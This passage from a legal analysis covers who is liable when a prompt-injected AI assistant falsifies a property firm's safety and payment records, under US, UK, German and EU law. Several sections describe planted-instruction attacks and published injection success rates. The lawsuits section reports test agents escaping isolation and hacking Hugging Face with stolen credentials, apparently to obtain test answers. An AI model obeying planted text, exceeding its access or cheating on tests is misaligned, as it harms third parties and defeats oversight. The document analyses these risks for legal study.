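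The plaintiffs have so far won only preliminary rulings. In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age claims for a group that may include millions of applicants (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). On 6 March 2026 it rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't cover such claims by job applicants (HR Dive, 2026). On 22 June 2026 it let claims under California law proceed too. Under that order, an agent is liable for its own part in the regulated activity, whether or not its customer is liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

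A developer whose assistant closes repair jobs has arguably taken over one of the property firm's functions in the same way. But Mobley relies on statutes that cover an employer's agents, and the tenant has no similar statute, so the tenant would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. If the tenant succeeded, the developer would become a second defendant, but the firm would not be released.

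### California's law against blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, the section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". That wording covers the model supplier, the developer and the deploying firm, as well as the clerk, if read literally.

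A federation of labour unions supported the bill, and the technology industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified what defendants could still argue. The final text preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence of the comparative fault (share of blame) of any other person or entity.

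If California law governed the property-firm case, the firm could still argue that an inspection would not have revealed the boiler fault. The developer could still dispute foreseeability and blame the firm's permissions, the clerk's approval and the fraudster. The section gives the tenant no new claim, so the tenant would need to prove negligence or find another ground for suing.

The section may matter less after a prompt injection than after an accident like the one at PocketOS. Most defendants would rather argue that a criminal directed the manipulated assistant than that it acted autonomously, and the section does not stop them from blaming the criminal.

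### The FTC chairman's view

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, also rejects the idea that AI is a culprit in its own right. In the 25 September 2026 remarks that also covered audit trails, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan quotes the remark in *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, and adds that Ferguson saw no need yet for new laws. Days later, news reports said that the agency had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, over incidents in which agents had operated outside their test environments.

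That comparison leaves open who pays when a stranger gave the instruction. Ferguson's earlier record suggests a narrower test. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, a writing service whose tool could generate fake reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought a supplier should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. He supported a case brought the same day against DoNotPay, which had deceived consumers about what its AI could do. On that view, a developer that advertised its assistant as immune to planted instructions would be more likely to be held liable than one that admitted the risk.

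Brinsa also cautions that no rule, statute or court decision supports the September remarks. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*, the agency's position at an April 2026 Senate hearing was that it enforces existing statutes and is not a general regulator of AI.

### Whether a manipulated assistant acts for the attacker

The firm has a better defence than blaming the AI, which is to argue that it authorised the assistant to keep accurate records, and that once the assistant followed the planted text, it was acting for the fraudster without the firm's authority. This argument has support in the law on employees. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who leaked the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a private vendetta. The firm would argue that a program carrying out a criminal's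 instructions is just as far from its business.

The argument's strength depends on the kind of authority at issue. Under the American rules that Frankfurt Kurnit summarises, a principal (the party for whom an agent acts) gives actual authority by telling or allowing the agent to do something. For an AI agent, evidence of that authority may include settings, permission switches and the firm's habit of letting it do a certain task without intervening. The firm could plausibly deny that this authority covered edits dictated by a fraudster.

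Apparent authority is harder to deny, because it depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. The wholesaler who receives an order from the firm's usual system can't see the planted text that prompted it. The fraudster could not rely on apparent authority, because he knows the assistant was manipulated. If the firm learns what happened and installs the boilers anyway, it may ratify the order, which means approving it after the fact.

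Courts already deal with two frauds that resemble an injection. In one, a fraudster deceives an employee into changing a supplier's account number. The change still counts as the firm's act, because the employee had the power to make it and was trying to do the job. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Philipp v. Barclays Bank* (2023). Fraudsters had tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 abroad, but she gave the bank the instructions herself, and the bank had to follow them.

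In the other fraud, a thief steals a password and logs in. Nobody acting for the account holder has decided anything, and the law treats the holder more leniently. In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a man had used his wife's eBay account, without her knowledge, to offer restaurant fittings for sale. The court held that she had no contract with the bidder, even if she had failed to keep her password safe.

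An injected assistant has something in common with both. Planted text may work like a lie that could also fool a person, such as a letter announcing new bank details. It may also be a bare command, such as an instruction to mark every open job as done, which no clerk would obey if it appeared in a contractor's letter. In the second case, the attacker seems to have taken over the assistant. David C's warning that an attacker may gain the equivalent of direct access to the assistant's tools supports the firm's position there.

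But the fraudster never had the firm's credentials. The firm gave them to a program, then let that program read strangers' documents and edit the supplier file. Unlike a password thief, who gets around the firm's controls, the fraudster used access that the firm had chosen to give the program. The case is therefore usually closer to that of a deceived employee, particularly when the victim is an outsider who had no way to protect themselves.

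The password comparison also would not protect a careless firm against every claim. In 2009 the same German court held that someone who fails to secure his eBay login can be liable for infringements that another person commits through the account. A standing instruction to ignore commands in documents would not be a complete defence either. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who had obstructed a rival's bus, even though the company had forbidden its drivers to do so.

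The firm's argument is strongest where liability depends on intent. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony in which the law professor Paul Ohm said that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents because the main federal statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. If planted text caused the assistant to break into a contractor's system, nobody at the firm would have intended the break-in.

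The argument is even weaker in the property-firm case because the clerk was serving the firm when approving the edits, even if the assistant was serving the fraudster when it prepared them.

### Duties over personal data

The firm has separate duties if the edits corrupt personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. A repair history for a named tenant's home probably qualifies. So do the bank details of a contractor who trades as an individual, but a limited company's bank details generally do not. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the firm is the controller, meaning it decides why and how the data is used. The developer that runs the assistant for the firm is normally a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions.

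Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to take security measures appropriate to the risk, including measures that protect the data's integrity. The definition of a personal data breach includes accidental or unlawful alteration, so a breach can occur even if no data leave the firm. Under article 33, the firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A false record of a boiler inspection clearly could put people at risk. Article 34 requires the firm to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high, and a prompt warning might reach the tenant before they are exposed to fumes.

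Article 82 gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in December 2023, after hackers had published Bulgarian tax agency data on more than six million people. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequate security. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it cannot escape liability merely because a criminal caused the damage. The firm would therefore have to explain why an assistant that read strangers' documents could close safety inspections, and the tenant would not have to prove that the firm's security was poor.

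In an April 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the court held that a controller cannot avoid liability simply by saying that someone under its authority failed to follow instructions. The firm must prove that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The tenant could argue that the developer's system acted outside those instructions when it followed a stranger's text. The argument is untested, and the developer would answer that it ran the service as agreed. If both companies are liable, the tenant can claim the whole loss from either. Poisoning is an unusual kind of damage for a data protection claim, but the GDPR's preamble lists physical damage among the risks of processing.

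### The tenant and the contractor

Attribution matters less to the tenant than the firm might hope. If the firm had undertaken to arrange boiler inspections, it failed to arrange this one, and the assistant's false entry only explains why. British regulations, for example, require landlords to have gas appliances checked at least every twelve months, whatever system they use to keep track. The firm can argue that it took due care because it reasonably believed the inspection had taken place, but that argument depends on how reasonable it was to trust a record that the assistant could change.

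Attribution would matter more if the firm had passed the false entry on. Suppose the tenant smelled fumes, looked at the firm's website and read that an engineer had just inspected the boiler. That statement would be the firm's, as it was in *Moffatt*, and a tenant would have even less reason than an airline passenger to look for a page that contradicted it.

The contractor has a simpler claim because the firm owes it 400,000 euros for work done. Sending that sum to a fraudster does not normally settle the debt, so the firm has to pay again unless the contractor did something that shifts the loss. The contractor doesn't need to prove that the assistant's edit was the firm's act or that anyone was careless. The firm's loss is the second payment.

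Attribution could still affect whether the firm owes interest. EU law on late commercial payments sets the rate at no less than eight percentage points above the European Central Bank's reference rate, and those eight points alone come to 32,000 euros a year on this debt. The debtor owes no interest if it was not responsible for the delay. The firm could argue that the fraudster was responsible, but the contractor would point out that the firm's own clerk had approved the new account number.

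## What negligence law expects of developer, firm and user

A person who sues in negligence has to prove four things: that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have (the breach), that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. The tenant in the property-firm case can probably prove all four against the firm. The firm has a weaker negligence claim against the developer for the stolen 400,000 euros, even if the developer was plainly careless, because the loss is purely financial.

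### Who owes a duty to whom

Manufacturers owe a duty to people who never bought anything from them. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car with a defective wheel, even though he had bought it from a dealer. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Maarten Herbosch identifies two such duties for software developers, to build reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it.

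The developer may not owe a duty of care to the tenant. A developer that markets its assistant to property managers for tracking inspections can easily foresee that a false entry might leave a dangerous boiler running. The seller of a general office assistant has a better argument that it could not foresee this. The model supplier's argument is stronger still, because its model could end up in almost any product.

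Herbosch finds that deploying AI creates no separate duty. A deployer's duty depends on its relationship with the victim, as a doctor's does, though everyone has a general duty to take care not to injure others physically. The property firm looks after the tenant's home, so its duty is hard to dispute.

The clerk owes the firm reasonable care under the employment contract. The clerk might also owe the tenant a duty of care, since approving a false safety record can put someone in physical danger.

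### Whether prompt injection is foreseeable

Negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, lists prompt injection among the reasons an agent may depart from its user's instructions, and warns of a "responsibility gap" in which neither developer nor user answers for the result because neither could predict it. Krook is writing about crimes, which usually require intent or a similar state of mind, whereas negligence requires less. As Herbosch points out, a defendant needs to foresee only the category of harm. A developer can know that people will try to mislead its assistant and that some will succeed, even if it can't know which sentence in which invoice will do so.

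In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic wrote a month earlier that no browser agent was immune to it. Both statements match the view that David C published for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Anthropic has also published failure rates for Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent, in a February 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks). In the tests, an automated attacker planted instructions in the material the model worked on. No attack succeeded in coding tasks. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6%, and Anthropic's safeguards lowered that to 57.1%. Anthropic has since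 released newer models, so these figures are better evidence of what a developer knew in early 2026 than of the risk today.

Outside tests support this. In a 2025 competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded.

These figures come from determined attackers in test settings, so they do not measure a particular firm's chance of suffering a loss in a given year. They show why a low success rate is a weak defence. Fraudsters send invoices in bulk, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

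A firm that buys an assistant can read the same publications on prompt injection as the developer, so it too will struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. But an untrained clerk may never have heard of prompt injection.

### Breach and the Learned Hand test

Reasonable care doesn't mean preventing every accident. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand proposed comparing costs. A precaution is due when its cost is less than the expected loss it prevents. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss L from P₁ to P₂, a reasonable person takes it when its cost B satisfies:

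B < (P₁ − P₂) × L

Suppose the property firm could hold any batch that changes bank details until someone has phoned the contractor on a known number and reviewed the other edits. The hold costs 15,000 euros a year in staff time and delay, and cuts the yearly chance of losing the full 650,000 euros from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is 3% of 650,000, or 19,500 euros a year. This exceeds the cost, so under the Hand test the firm is careless if it omits the hold. These figures are assumed, and a real court would have little data on the probabilities.

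The answer also depends on what the hold catches. If it stops the new account number but not the boiler entry, it protects about 400,000 euros, and the expected saving falls to 12,000 euros, less than the hold costs. A court hearing the tenant's claim might count only the danger to other people, in which case the expected saving is 3% of 200,000 euros, or 6,000 euros.

The tenant's lawyer would therefore do better to complain about a different missing precaution, such as a rule that the assistant can never close a safety inspection. Staff would need a few minutes to close each inspection by hand, and the rule relates directly to the injury.

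The developer can spread the cost of a precaution across its customers. Suppose it could spend 2 million euros once on a feature that requires separate confirmation of every change to payment details or safety records. With 20,000 customers, that is 100 euros each. For a customer with 650,000 euros at stake, the feature is worth having if it lowers the chance of the loss by at least one in 6,500. Most customers have less at stake, and the extra prompts take up their time, but the developer can clearly afford precautions that would be too expensive for any one customer to justify.

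The Hand test also limits what a victim can demand. Herbosch accepts that a developer can always train a model further, but at some point the extra training costs more than it is worth. A victim would have a stronger claim arguing that the developer left out a cheap confirmation step than arguing that it should have built a model immune to planted text.

A court might look at published standards to decide what was reasonable. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It recommends giving the model as little access as possible and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with a companion document on generative AI that covers prompt injection. Neither organisation's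 guidance is law, but a firm that ignored both would have to explain why.

Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's decisions, the owners of two tugboats were liable for sending them out without working radios, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

The firm will say it did require human approval, since the clerk approved the batch. But the clerk is held to the standard of a reasonable clerk with the same training, information and time. If comparing each edit with the documents behind it takes two minutes, checking all 140 would take four hours and forty minutes. Herbosch acknowledges that manually verifying every output would remove much of an agent's value, and sees a good case for a slightly lower standard of care when people supervise repetitive tasks, because humans are bad at sustaining attention.

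The clerk's approval would look careless if the clerk had clicked past a prominent on-screen warning about a changed bank account. If the account number was one line among 140, with no warning or instruction to check it, the fault lies more with whoever designed the review.

### When a criminal causes the loss

The victim must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Herbosch considers this a significant challenge because even a well-designed agent sometimes makes harmful errors. Suppose better training would have cut the success rate of an attack from 10% to 6%. The training would then have stopped four of every ten successful attacks. American civil cases usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a victim couldn't prove that the training would have stopped the attack on them. Some courts compensate patients for a lost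 chance of recovery, but Herbosch says they do so mainly in medical malpractice cases.

Causation is easier to prove when the victim complains about loose permissions, because an assistant without write access to bank details could not have changed them. A well-advised victim would therefore focus more on what the assistant was permitted to do than on how easily it was fooled.

The developer and the firm will both argue that the fraudster caused the loss. A stranger's deliberate crime often relieves an earlier careless party of liability, but usually not when the crime is the risk that party should have guarded against. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, adopts this exception in section 449.

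In the English case *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The decorator was held liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to computers in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had stolen the data of 62,000 current and former employees of a healthcare company, and criminals used it to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data and that the hackers' crime did not by itself excuse the employer.

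The defence still works if the defendant had no reason to expect the crime. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect a fire. A developer that has published its own prompt injection failure rates does have reason to expect an attack, so its position is much closer to the decorator's.

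The tenant must also show carelessness about the kind of harm that happened. A missing check on bank details is carelessness about money, so the tenant would have to rely on the lack of a safeguard for safety records.

The clerk's approval came after any mistake by the developer, so the developer may argue that the clerk broke the chain of causation. Herbosch doubts this argument will often succeed. Under the American theory of "enabling torts", a party can be liable for carelessness that made someone else's carelessness possible. Herbosch adds that releasing the developer from liability would be bad policy, because developers would then design their products to highlight customers' mistakes instead of reducing harm.

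### Why financial losses are hard to recover

The tenant can sue the developer for a physical injury if the developer owed them a duty. The stolen 400,000 euros are pure economic loss, and negligence law imposes no general duty to avoid causing such loss.

*Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973) is the standard English illustration. Workmen digging up a road cut the electric cable that supplied a factory. The Court of Appeal allowed the factory to recover the fall in value of the metal in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on further batches it could not melt while the power was off. Without such a limit, one severed cable could make a contractor liable to every business in the district. Judges also reason that businesses can protect themselves by contract or insurance.

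The property firm's contract with the developer can make a negligence claim harder. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), California's Supreme Court rejected a borrower's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his request to modify a loan, because the claim arose from the loan contract. A Californian court would probably also require the firm to rely on its contract, under which it can recover at most 60,000 euros.

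German law reaches a similar result through section 823(1) of the Civil Code, which protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not money as such.

As an exception, English courts allow negligence claims for financial loss when a professional has taken responsibility for a client's affairs, and a developer that promised to keep the firm's supplier records accurate might qualify. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court allowed the employees to claim for financial loss because the duty to protect their data did not depend on a contract. Neither exception clearly covers an ordinary software sale, and a liability cap that covers negligence would still apply to the firm's claim.

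The firm can claim the 50,000 euros for restoring the records only if the court treats the records as property. Otherwise that cost is pure economic loss too.

A careless developer could therefore face a realistic negligence claim for only 200,000 of the 650,000 euros. This weakens its incentive to spend even 100 euros per customer on a better confirmation step. Herbosch makes a related complaint about American product liability law, which excludes purely economic harm.

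### Why the clerk rarely pays

In many countries the tenant could sue the clerk, because employees remain liable for their own negligence even when their employer is also liable. This rarely happens, because the employer usually has more money and often has insurance, and the victim needs to prove the same carelessness either way. In France, an employee who stays within the limits of the job has generally not been personally liable to outsiders since a 2000 decision of the Cour de cassation, the country's highest civil court.

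The firm could also pay the tenant and then try to recover the money from the clerk. English law allowed this in *Lister v. Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), where a lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer's insurer paid the father and recovered the sum from the son in the employer's name. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to enforce the right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

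Other legal systems protect employees more directly. In German labour courts, an employee owes nothing for slight negligence and part of the loss for ordinary negligence. A grossly negligent employee may owe the full loss, though the court can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the employee's pay. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

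A Scottish case closely resembles the clerk's. Patricia Reilly, an employee of Peebles Media Group, made a series of payments after receiving emails that appeared to come from her boss. The bank refunded part of the money, and the company sued her for the remaining sum of about £108,000. The Court of Session rejected the claim in 2019. An employer would have an even harder time blaming the clerk, who only approved a list that an assistant had prepared, whereas Reilly typed in the payments herself.

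A firm can still discipline or dismiss the clerk, which may matter more to the clerk than a lawsuit, but doing so does not replace the lost money.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

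On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so, and by taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant". The group also cites the state's new bar on blaming an AI's autonomy. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The case is at an early stage, and these claims are still allegations.

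California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November for unfair business practices and public nuisance. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta is seeking court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money and penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

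Neither suit will settle who pays for a harmful edit. Hugging Face is not the plaintiff in either, and neither rests on an ordinary negligence claim. More importantly, OpenAI both built the agents and was running them for its own purposes. No outsider had planted instructions, and no customer had set permissions or approved anything. When a customer's assistant follows a fraudster's text, its developer can blame both the fraudster and the customer. It would also be hard to show that such a developer "knowingly" entered anyone's system.

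The suits may still influence what negligence law expects a defendant to foresee. If a court accepts that earlier escapes made the July attack foreseeable, a victim of prompt injection will argue that earlier injections made theirs foreseeable too. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

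### Yao's interaction log

Foreseeability shows that several parties should have taken care, but not which of them failed to. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes using the interaction log to find out. The log is a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. A court would look in it for the point where the agent left the task the user had authorised.

Yao distinguishes three situations. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaboration, either the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the human acts on it. In "autonomous drift", the agent abandons the user's goal for another.

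Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and woke to find it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao classes this as collaboration because the sponsorship was a means to the man's goal, although he never authorised it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would then tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without confirmation.

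To classify a harmful step, the court asks four questions:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did the step cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible or affecting a third party, without confirmation?

In the property-firm case, the answer depends on the edit. Someone had asked the assistant to keep contractor records current, and changing an account number after reading a contractor's document is an intelligible step in that task. Yao would probably call this collaboration. Closing a boiler inspection because of the same document has no such connection with the task, so it looks like drift, for which Yao would free the user of liability and hold the developer strictly liable. It seems odd to apply different rules to two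 edits that came from the same document and the same attack.

None of Yao's four cases involves planted instructions, and the framework does not fit such attacks well. Drift describes an agent that changes its own goals, but here a criminal supplied the new goal. The framework's first question also becomes ambiguous, because the fraudster is also a human who set a goal.

The fourth question depends on what counts as confirmation. Yao would require the agent to describe each high-risk act and obtain express approval for it. One click on a batch of 140 edits hardly meets that standard, so the framework would favour the clerk. Yao concedes that people may get used to confirmation requests and that nobody has tested the proposal against court decisions or ordinary users' behaviour.

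Yao's discussion of evidence is the part most useful for prompt injection cases, which depend heavily on a record of what the assistant read. If the developer or the firm controlled the logging and the record is missing or incomplete, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against that party. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from keeping poor records.

### Operational agency

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts look for evidence of human fault in an AI system's behaviour, without treating the system as a legal person. They use three observable features of the system as proxies: its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A graph then maps how developers, deployers, users and AI systems affected one another, so that a court can trace and apportion blame.

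Treating the assistant's goal as a stand-in for intent could mislead a court after an injection. The assistant tried to redirect a payment, but that goal was the fraudster's and is no evidence of what the developer or the firm wanted. The safety architecture is far more informative, since somebody decided that an outside document could lead to a change in the supplier file. A court would examine something close to this in an ordinary negligence case anyway.

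The graph would help in a case with many participants because it could trace the fraudster's text from the firm's inbox, through the supplier's model and the developer's software, to the clerk's screen. The court would still have to decide what each party should have done at its point on the graph, and the Hand test is better suited to that.

### Herbosch's sliding scale

Herbosch thinks existing law needs adjustment more than replacement. Someone who never chose to deal with the AI, like the tenant, should have a claim against both developer and deployer. The developer should in principle be strictly liable, because that would encourage it to improve the product and explain its limits. The deployer should be liable for negligence, and held to a higher standard the more it knew and the more freely it chose to rely on the agent. Herbosch would also allow insurance or public funds to cover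 part of the cost when an AI system benefits society widely.

This account fits the property firm reasonably well, because the firm chose the assistant, set its permissions and could read the warnings. The firm should bear more of the loss if the developer plainly warned it that a contractor's document could make the assistant change bank details than if the developer advertised the automation as safe.

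Warnings are easy to publish, however, and under this approach a developer could shift much of the responsibility to its customers by issuing enough of them. Herbosch recognizes part of this problem, cautioning that too many warnings make people less attentive. A warning also helps only a reader who can act on it. Telling a small property manager that prompt injection remains unsolved does little good if the product has no setting that stops the assistant from editing payment details.

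Herbosch's account only partly fits this case. It expressly excludes vulnerabilities to hacking from its analysis of defects, so applying that analysis to planted instructions takes an extra step. Herbosch's deployer is also often a single person, such as a doctor who chooses an AI tool and checks its results, whereas in the property-firm case the firm chose the tool and the clerk checked the results. If liability should rise with knowledge and freedom of choice, the clerk should bear very little of it.

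## When the assistant counts as a defective product

The tenant can also sue the developer under strict product liability. The tenant would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the poisoning, but not that the developer was careless.

In Europe, this liability comes mainly from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must provide, so the tenant would sue under a national statute that follows the directive's wording. Its articles are binding, and the numbered recitals before them help courts interpret them.

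### Which losses the directive covers

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. The 1985 directive did not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it was covered. Under Recital 13, the method of supply doesn't matter, and the examples given include cloud services and AI systems. The property firm's assistant is therefore a product, and its developer is a manufacturer, even if the firm only ever opened the assistant in a web browser. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's flaws.

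Under article 5, only natural persons (human beings, not companies) can claim, so the property firm has no claim if it is a company. A property manager who trades as an individual would satisfy article 5 but not article 6, which limits compensation to personal injury (including death), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Pure economic loss alone is not enough, so the firm cannot recover the stolen 400,000 euros this way. For the same reason, the contractor cannot claim for the unpaid bill, even if the contractor is a self-employed plumber.

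The directive does not cover the firm's other loss, the 50,000 euros spent on restoring its records. It generally covers the cost of restoring corrupted data, but article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes, which clearly includes a property manager's supplier file.

The exclusion is stricter for data than for other property. If soot from the boiler ruined a laptop that the tenant used for both personal and work purposes, the tenant could claim for the laptop, because article 6 excludes only property used exclusively for work. The tenant could not claim for a file on the laptop if they sometimes used the file for work. According to recital 22, the European Union made the rule for data stricter to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

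The directive covers the tenant's 200,000 euros because they are damages for personal injury. The tenant can recover all financial losses that follow from the injury, such as medical bills and lost wages. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law, so the same poisoning could lead to a larger award in one country than in another.

As in negligence, the developer realistically risks liability only for the tenant's claim of 200,000 euros. The directive makes that claim easier to win but does not create one for the other 450,000 euros.

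### Whether an assistant that obeys planted text is defective

Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court applies the expectations of the public at large, not those of this particular tenant or firm. It must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the effect of other products connected to this one, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

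The developer will argue that the public is not entitled to something nobody can build, such as a model that never obeys planted text. The argument is serious because product liability has never required absolute safety. But the product is the whole assistant, not just the model, so the tenant can complain, as in negligence, that the developer let outside text close a boiler inspection without a separate check. Strict liability and negligence are similar here because a court is unlikely to call a design unsafe without asking what a safer one would have looked like.

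How the developer advertised the assistant also matters. Even if the developer sold it as a general office assistant and never intended it to close boiler inspections, the tenant can still argue that customers predictably connect such assistants to every kind of record they keep.

A later version that resists injection better does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Under recital 31, a warning about injection cannot make a defective assistant safe.

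The developer can also object that the assistant supplied only information, which recital 13 states is not a product. The assistant changed an entry in a register that people relied on, and did nothing to the boiler itself. In a 2021 case against the publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The reader who sued had followed a printed tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

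The developer would compare the false inspection entry to that misprint. The tenant's best answer is that the software itself malfunctioned, because it changed a record on a stranger's orders. Under Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", which fits this case better than it fits a newspaper column. The tenant seems to have the stronger argument, but no court has applied the new directive yet.

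### Proving the defect

The tenant has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but will know almost nothing about how the assistant works. Under article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form. The tenant would want the log of what the assistant read before it closed the inspection, and the results of the developer's tests for prompt injection.

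However, the firm may hold the log, and article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. National law determines whether the tenant can obtain evidence from anyone else. This gives the tenant a practical reason to sue the firm as well, though a well-advised tenant would probably do so anyway.

Article 10 allows the court to presume parts of the tenant's case unless the defendant disproves them. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The tenant could argue that closing an inspection on a fraudster's instruction is just as obvious a malfunction. The developer would reply that the malfunction was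 not obvious, because a clerk looked at the edit and approved it.

Another presumption will probably help the tenant more. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 gives the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. An expert might then make the tenant's case by giving the same document to the same version of the assistant a few hundred times and counting how often it closes the inspection. The developer may have retired that version before the trial, which would make its old test results more important.

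This threshold may vary by country. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The directive generally prohibits member states from being stricter or more lenient than its text, so the courts may have to decide whether the proposed wording is allowed.

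### The developer's defences

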